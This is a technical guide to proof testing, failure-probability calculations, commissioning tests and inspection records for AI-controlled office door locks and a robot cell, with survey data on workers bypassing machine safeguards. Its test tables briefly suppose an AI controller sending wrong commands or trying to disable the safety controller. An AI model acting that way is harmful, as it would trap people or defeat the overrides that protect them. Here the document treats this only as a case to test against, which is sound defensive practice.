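Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between proof tests. If a test has just shown that the release works, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt while that number is small. The chance rises from zero after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is

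PFDavg ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

With one failure per million hours, an assumed rate, the results are:

| Proof test | T | PFDavg | Expected failures among 100 doors in one evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,760 hours | 0.0044 | 0.44 |
| Every three months | 2,190 hours | 0.0011 | 0.11 |
| Every month | 730 hours | 0.00037 | 0.04 |

An expected 0.44 failures means roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one door stays locked. The expected number is twice as high on the day before the annual test.

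A building's own test records can supply a failure rate to replace the assumed one. A single door with this λ would pass an average of about 114 annual tests before failing one, so a clean record for one door is weak evidence that its failure rate is this low. Among 100 doors, about one should fail each year. If five fail in a year, λ is closer to six per million hours, and PFDavg with yearly tests is about 0.025. A release that fails a yearly test has been out of order for six months on average.

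*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), limits the formula to systems that people need no more than once a year and no more than twice per test interval. If an AI controller wrongly locks the office every month and the inspector comes once a year, people will need the exit button too often to meet either limit. Someone trying to leave is then likely to discover a failed exit button before the inspector does.

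The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, calls this unrealistic in *Effects on PFDavg*. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of the failures because nobody ever triggers the fire-alarm relay, and the lock stays in service for 15 years. The failures the test detects contribute 0.0039 to PFDavg, and those it misses contribute 0.0066. Testing monthly would cut the contribution from detected failures to 0.0003 but leave the 0.0066 unchanged. Triggering the relay during the yearly test would therefore lower PFDavg more than running the incomplete test every month.

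### Two releases and the faults they share

A second release helps because the door stays locked only if both have failed. If each fails independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that both have failed t hours after a test is about (λt)². Averaged over the interval T between tests, that chance is (λT)²/3. With yearly tests, the average is 0.000026, or one in 39,000.

Real releases share some causes of failure. The same damp may corrode both sets of contacts, or one electrician may wire both buttons wrongly. Engineers represent this with a fraction β, the share of failures that disable both channels together:

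PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT/2.

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 0.000023 and the second is 0.000219, for a total of about 0.00024, so the shared causes account for nine-tenths of the result. A third release with the same weakness would only lower the total to 0.00022, so money is better spent on making the first two less alike.

If both releases depend on one power supply, Lundteigen and Rausand add that supply to the calculation as a separate part that must work. For example, two buttons that can each withdraw a motorised bolt may rely on the same backup battery during a power cut. If the battery also fails undetected once per million hours, it adds 0.0044 during a power cut, bringing the total to 0.0046, so the second button provides almost no benefit. The same is true of "unlock" commands from a guard's screen and a phone app if both travel through one network switch.

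An inside lever and a fire-alarm relay have little in common, but a warped door frame can defeat both. The proof test therefore has to include opening the door, not just hearing the lock click.

A fault that disables both releases stays hidden for six months on average if both are tested together once a year, but for only three months if one is tested in January and the other in July. The tester has to check the second release immediately if the first one fails.

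Repairs can cancel the benefit of a second release. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, with the same failure rate and yearly tests, technicians disconnect both channels during a month-long repair, which adds 0.00146 to PFDavg, nearly 60 times the contribution from independent hidden failures. The working release should stay in service during the repair. If that is impossible, a guard can hold the door open, or the manager can close the room.

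### The performance level of an emergency stop

Machine builders usually count dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand, because a gate switch may operate many times a day. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain that ISO 13849-1 limits its scope to this kind of use. Baudoin and Bello (2014), in *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function*, give the bands for each performance level:

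| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A designer works out a circuit's level from its structure, the life of its components, how many faults it detects, and what its channels share. An IDEC example gives the component data for an emergency stop.

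The button has two contacts, each starting its own channel. Both channels pass through a safety relay module, and each ends at a contactor that can cut the motor's power. This is Category 4, the most fault-tolerant structure in the standard.

**Component life.** B10D is the number of operations by which 10 per cent of components have failed dangerously. IDEC uses 100,000 for each button contact and 2,000,000 for what are evidently the contactors. Dividing B10D by a tenth of the yearly operations gives the mean time to a dangerous failure. If people press the button once a week, each contact gets about 19,000 years. If the contactors also switch whenever the gate opens, say 12,500 times a year, they get 1,600 years. The relay module's maker gives 243 years. One whole channel then has

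1 / (1/19,000 + 1/1,600 + 1/243) ≈ 209 years,

or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. These long times are failure rates turned upside down, and nobody expects a contactor to last 1,600 years.

**Diagnostic coverage** is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects by itself, which is 99 per cent in IDEC's example. A feedback circuit like the one Eaton describes can check whether a contactor has opened, and prevent a restart if its contacts have welded.

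The designer also has to guard against common-cause failures, for example by routing the two channels' cables separately. If 2 per cent of dangerous failures still disable both channels, they add about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the circuit's dangerous failure rate. Undetected independent failures add very little, so the circuit falls within performance level e.

A circuit's structure can limit its performance level even when its components are excellent. A single channel with a 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ probability of dangerous failure per hour falls within the range for level d, but a single channel without monitoring (Category 1) can reach only level c. Hauke and colleagues include a start/stop circuit with an emergency stop at level c. Combining good parts can also lower the level. According to Baudoin and Bello, four level-e subsystems in series give only level d.

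The calculation leaves out some faults. IDEC's example excludes mechanical faults in the button, provided the number of operations stays within a limit. If the red knob breaks away from its contact block, pressing it opens neither contact, so the second channel gives no extra protection. Monitoring also can't detect a stuck button contact until somebody presses the button, so an inspector should press every button.

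### Why an AI controller has no failure rate

The formulas describe random failures. Two identical relays wear out at different times, and replacing a failed one restores the original chance of failure. An AI controller's errors are systematic: they follow from how developers built and trained it. If a model mistakes a crouching technician for a toolbox, it may do so every time it receives a similar picture. A fresh copy will make the same mistake, so β is 100 per cent for that picture.

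The error rate also depends on the conditions in view. Suppose a person detector misses one person in 10,000 in clear air but one in five through smoke. If one view in 1,000 contains smoke or steam, the detector misses about 3 people in 10,000 overall. In a fire, when almost every view contains smoke, it misses about one in five, even though nothing in the model has failed or worn out.

Ordinary software also has systematic errors, which engineers deal with through detailed specifications, reviews and tests. But a learned model has no list of rules to review, and its errors may come from its training data, such as badge records that leave out night cleaners. *The application of artificial intelligence in functional safety*, a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, has a section on systematic errors caused by data.

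*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) noted that the basic standard, IEC 61508, treats failure as a matter of probability and that there was little guidance on AI in safety functions. ISO and the IEC have since published their technical report, which lists the complexity of the surroundings and changes through learning among its risk factors. But *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) still describes how to verify learned subsystems in safety-critical uses as an open question.

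A supplier could instead estimate the chance of an error per decision from a large number of trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's probability of failure is below 0.0044 per demand, the tester needs 683 trials in a row without a failure. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble real emergencies, and the tester has to start again when the model changes. For most doors and robots, it is simpler to leave the AI controller out of the calculation and treat its wrong commands as occasions when people need the override.

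### Tests before the system goes into use

The calculations assume that the installer connected everything correctly, which only on-site tests can confirm. Acceptance checklists for doors already include several of these tests. One on SafetyCulture, a site for inspection templates, covers whether the door releases in response to a fire alarm, power loss, exit button, override switch and motion sensor. AI control adds other conditions to test, including a frozen controller, a lost network connection and wrong commands.

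The tester should write down the pass criteria before the test, including times and distances, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the result. A second person stays outside the door with a way to open it, and everyone stays clear of the robot unless the test requires otherwise.

| Test | Pass at the office door | Pass at the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the mains | The door opens from inside, and does not trap anyone when power returns | The arm stops within its calculated distance, holds its load and does not restart when power returns |
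| Run the backup flat | The door opens from inside at every stage of the discharge | The brakes hold and the gripper keeps its load |
| Unplug the network | The door opens from inside, and the panel drops the old "lock" command | The arm stops within the watchdog's limit and stays still after reconnection |
| Freeze the AI controller | The result is the same as with the network unplugged | The result is the same as with the network unplugged |
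| Send wrong commands in the AI's name | A person inside can leave while the "lock" command repeats | The arm stays inside its limits, and has no power while the gate is open |
| Set off the fire alarm | The required locks release and stay released until a person resets them; fire doors close and latch | The robot reaches its agreed safe state and leaves the way out clear |
| Work each release by hand | Each one opens the door while the AI still commands "lock" | Each stop button and escape release works by itself |
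| Bring in people of different strength, in darkness | Everyone gets out unaided within the agreed time | Everyone can find and work the stop button and escape release, with the machine locked out |

For a door with a permitted delay, "opens from inside" means it opens within that delay. On a ward under controlled egress, staff must open the door by the method in the emergency plan.

The backup battery's voltage falls gradually as it runs flat, unlike when it is unplugged, so the access controller may stop working while the magnet still has enough current to hold the door shut. The tester should try the door every few minutes during the last part of the discharge and record how long the battery lasted.

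To freeze the AI controller, the tester can suspend the planning program but leave its computer and network connection running. Unplugging the computer is easier, but it doesn't reveal whether a background program keeps sending heartbeats after the planner has stopped. The tester should freeze the controller at the worst moment, such as just after a "lock" command or when the arm is at full speed.

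A test program should send wrong commands using the AI's own connection and permissions. Trying to trick the model into a mistake measures only the tester's skill at doing so. The program can order the door to lock with people inside, send the robot arm beyond its boundary, and try to start the robot with the gate open. Repeating a command hundreds of times a second also shows whether the extra messages delay the safety controller. The robot tests should begin at low speed.

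The fire-alarm test should start at a detector, because triggering the relay at the panel skips the wiring and programming between the detector and the relay. The tester can then repeat the test with the network unplugged, since a fire may damage the network.

The last test should include a wheelchair user, someone with a weak grip and someone who has never seen the door. They try the override first under emergency lighting and then with the lights off, with a helper standing by with a torch. If ten people chosen at random all succeed, as many as a quarter of users could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing people who are likely to struggle is therefore better than testing ten fit employees.

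### Routine tests, drills and records

According to iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2024), the 2024 edition of NFPA 101, an American safety code, requires at least yearly inspection of certain doors in schools, offices, shops, hotels, factories and several other kinds of building. These doors include those with panic hardware, those leading to exit stairs, and those with most of the special electric locks discussed earlier. Inspectors look at the door from both sides and check 13 items, including clear floor space, opening force, signs, emergency lighting and added security devices that block the way out. A qualified person tests the door, someone signs a written record, and the owner must repair defects "without delay."

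According to iDigHardware, the International Building Code has no equivalent inspection. NFPA 101 can allow more than 12 months between inspections under a written performance-based programme. Doubling the interval doubles PFDavg, so the owner should check the failure rate in past records before extending it.

A yearly inspection may still miss a special function. According to iDigHardware, NFPA 72, the fire alarm code, requires delayed-egress locks to be tested after installation, repair or replacement, and every year after that. That test probably concerns release by the fire alarm. The site's author knew of no specific rule for testing the 15-second release, apart from NFPA 101's inspection requirement for certain doors, but recommended testing it every year.

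Monthly tests take less time than a manager may expect. BuildingReports' *Fire & Life Safety Inspection Benchmark Report* (2022), from an American inspection-software company, gives an average of 1.8 minutes per security device, not counting travel to the site. At that rate, testing 100 doors takes 3 hours a month. Moving from yearly to monthly tests adds 33 hours of testing a year and cuts the expected number of failures in an evacuation from 0.44 to 0.04.

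A workable routine for the office and the robot cell would be:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Walk the escape routes, try the doors, and look for wedges, chains and stored boxes |
| Every month | Work every manual release and stop button, including the rarely used ones |
| Every year | Repeat the power, battery, network, frozen-controller and fire-alarm tests, and measure the robot's stopping distance |
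| After a repair | Test the repaired part and everything that shares its wiring |

NFPA 101 already requires a daily check of exits in schools and day-care centres. iDigHardware traces that rule to 1929 but doubts that many places enforce it.

A drill tests whether people can use the equipment, but nobody practises with the exit button if everyone leaves by the main entrance while its automatic sensor is working. The organiser can switch off the approach sensors for one drill and block the main stairs for another, with staff ready to end the exercise. At the robot, an operator can call out an imaginary hazard and time how long a colleague takes to press the right stop button.

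Records should give the device, the test, the measured result, the tester's name, and the software and model versions. "Opened in 1 second with the AI frozen" is more useful than "OK". Testers should record the door's condition before they oil or adjust it. If they free a stiff latch and then write "pass", the record omits the failure and the calculated λ is too low.

### Tests after a model or software update

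A model update can change when the AI controller sends commands, how quickly it responds and which functions it calls, even if the wiring stays the same. A new instruction to a language model can do the same, so it should count as an update.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | Lost network, frozen controller, wrong commands |
| The AI controller's permissions or account | Wrong commands, including attempts to disable the safety controller |
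| The program in the door panel, robot control or safety controller | Every commissioning test except the trial with different people |
| A lock, button, relay or brake | Power, fire-alarm and hand tests for that device |
| The room layout or the people who use it | The trial in darkness |
| A person detector that forms part of a safety function | Its full validation, plus the stopping distance |

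If the override is independent and the AI controller can only make requests, the tests repeated after an update need to show that the override still works, but not that every new decision is right. It is still worth replaying recorded scenes in which earlier versions made mistakes to check that those mistakes are gone, though the update may have introduced others.

A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may update it without telling the customer. The purchase contract should require notice of each change and let the customer keep the old version until the tests are complete. The system can also compare the model's version number with that of the last tested version and hold the robot in its safe state if they differ. A door should still open from inside, whatever version is running.

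### What inspections of exit equipment find

BuildingReports gives failure rates for equipment inspected in 2021:

| Equipment | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Electric strikes | 11.5% |
| Wireless locks | 22.8% |
| Emergency lights, in fire inspections | 18.8% |
| Batteries, in fire inspections | 11.6% |
| Batteries, in security inspections | 31.0% |

These figures come from the company's lists of the equipment that failed most often, so they don't represent all exit hardware. In the company's data, security devices as a whole failed 2.6 per cent of the time. The sample covers buildings whose inspectors use the company's software, and a "failure" may be an expired date, overdue maintenance or a room the inspector couldn't enter. A failed strike may also affect only people coming in.

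Even so, the assumed λ looks reasonable at best given these figures. If 11.5 per cent of strikes fail at a yearly inspection and only a tenth of those failures could trap someone, the rate of dangerous failures is about 1.3 per million hours. The battery figures are more worrying for any release that needs power, and the emergency-light figures are a reason to hold the trial in darkness.

Fire doors may do worse. Facilities Management Advisor's *Fire Door Inspections Are Rising* reports that some inspectors fail 75 to 90 per cent of them at the first inspection. These figures are anecdotal, and a door can fail inspection because it doesn't close properly, even though people can still leave through it.

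### Why people bypass safeguards

Safeguards can fail because people bypass them, as well as through wear. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, temporarily on 17.2 per cent and permanently on 10 per cent. A calculated PFDavg of 0.0044 for a gate switch is therefore a poor guide to whether the safeguard will work in a factory where people have taped a spare actuator into the switch on one gate in ten.

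The estimates varied widely, and DGUV recruited respondents partly through social media and trade fairs, so 27.2 per cent is a rough figure. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, an earlier German study by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), drew on about 1,000 experts and an investigation of some 200 machines. DGUV gives its result as at least 37 per cent of stationary machines. Most respondents in the later survey thought bypassing had declined over ten years, but the survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 per cent, which gives little sign of a decline there.

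People bypass safeguards mainly to get a job done. When asked which tasks most often led to bypassing, 63.3 per cent of respondents chose finding and clearing faults, 52.1 per cent setting up and 51.1 per cent repairs. These jobs often require someone to watch the machine move. If the machine stops whenever the gate opens and has no safe mode for close work, a technician looking for a jam has a strong reason to defeat the gate switch. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) also attributes most bypassing to flaws in how the manufacturer planned the protection. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) adds that bypassing affects newer machines as well as old ones.

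Managers often know about bypassing. In the DGUV survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents reported a case in which a superior knew of a bypass, and 21.3 per cent knew of a case in which the manufacturer's own staff had done the bypassing. Companies that tolerated bypassing had bypasses on 33 per cent of their machines, compared with 22.9 per cent in other companies. Bypassing had caused an accident in 36.8 per cent of the companies that tolerated it and 17.9 per cent of the others. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because small companies tolerated bypassing more and also had more of it. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts the number of injuries from bypassing at about 10,000 a year.

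European law makes the manufacturer partly responsible for this. IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards* explains that, under the Machinery Regulation, safeguards must not be easy to bypass and must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. A manufacturer that learns of regular bypassing has to look for the cause. The machine may need a special mode with an enabling device, one of the remedies suggested in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*.

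Survey respondents most often chose "intelligent" safeguards as a remedy (72.4 per cent), followed by a clear commitment from management (66.9 per cent). Intelligent safeguards include cameras that can tell a person from a machine. If these reduce needless stops, they would weaken one motive for bypassing safeguards, but a camera model that can cancel the scanner's stop brings back the danger described earlier.

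An inspector can look for bypasses in the machine's records. If the robot logs ten jams in a shift but the safety controller logs only two gate openings, somebody may be reaching the jams another way. The inspector should ask the technicians to show how they clear a jam, and promise not to punish them for the answer. If the safe method is much slower than the bypass, as lockout is when a jam takes only moments to clear, technicians will probably soon find a way around a new switch, even one that is harder to defeat.
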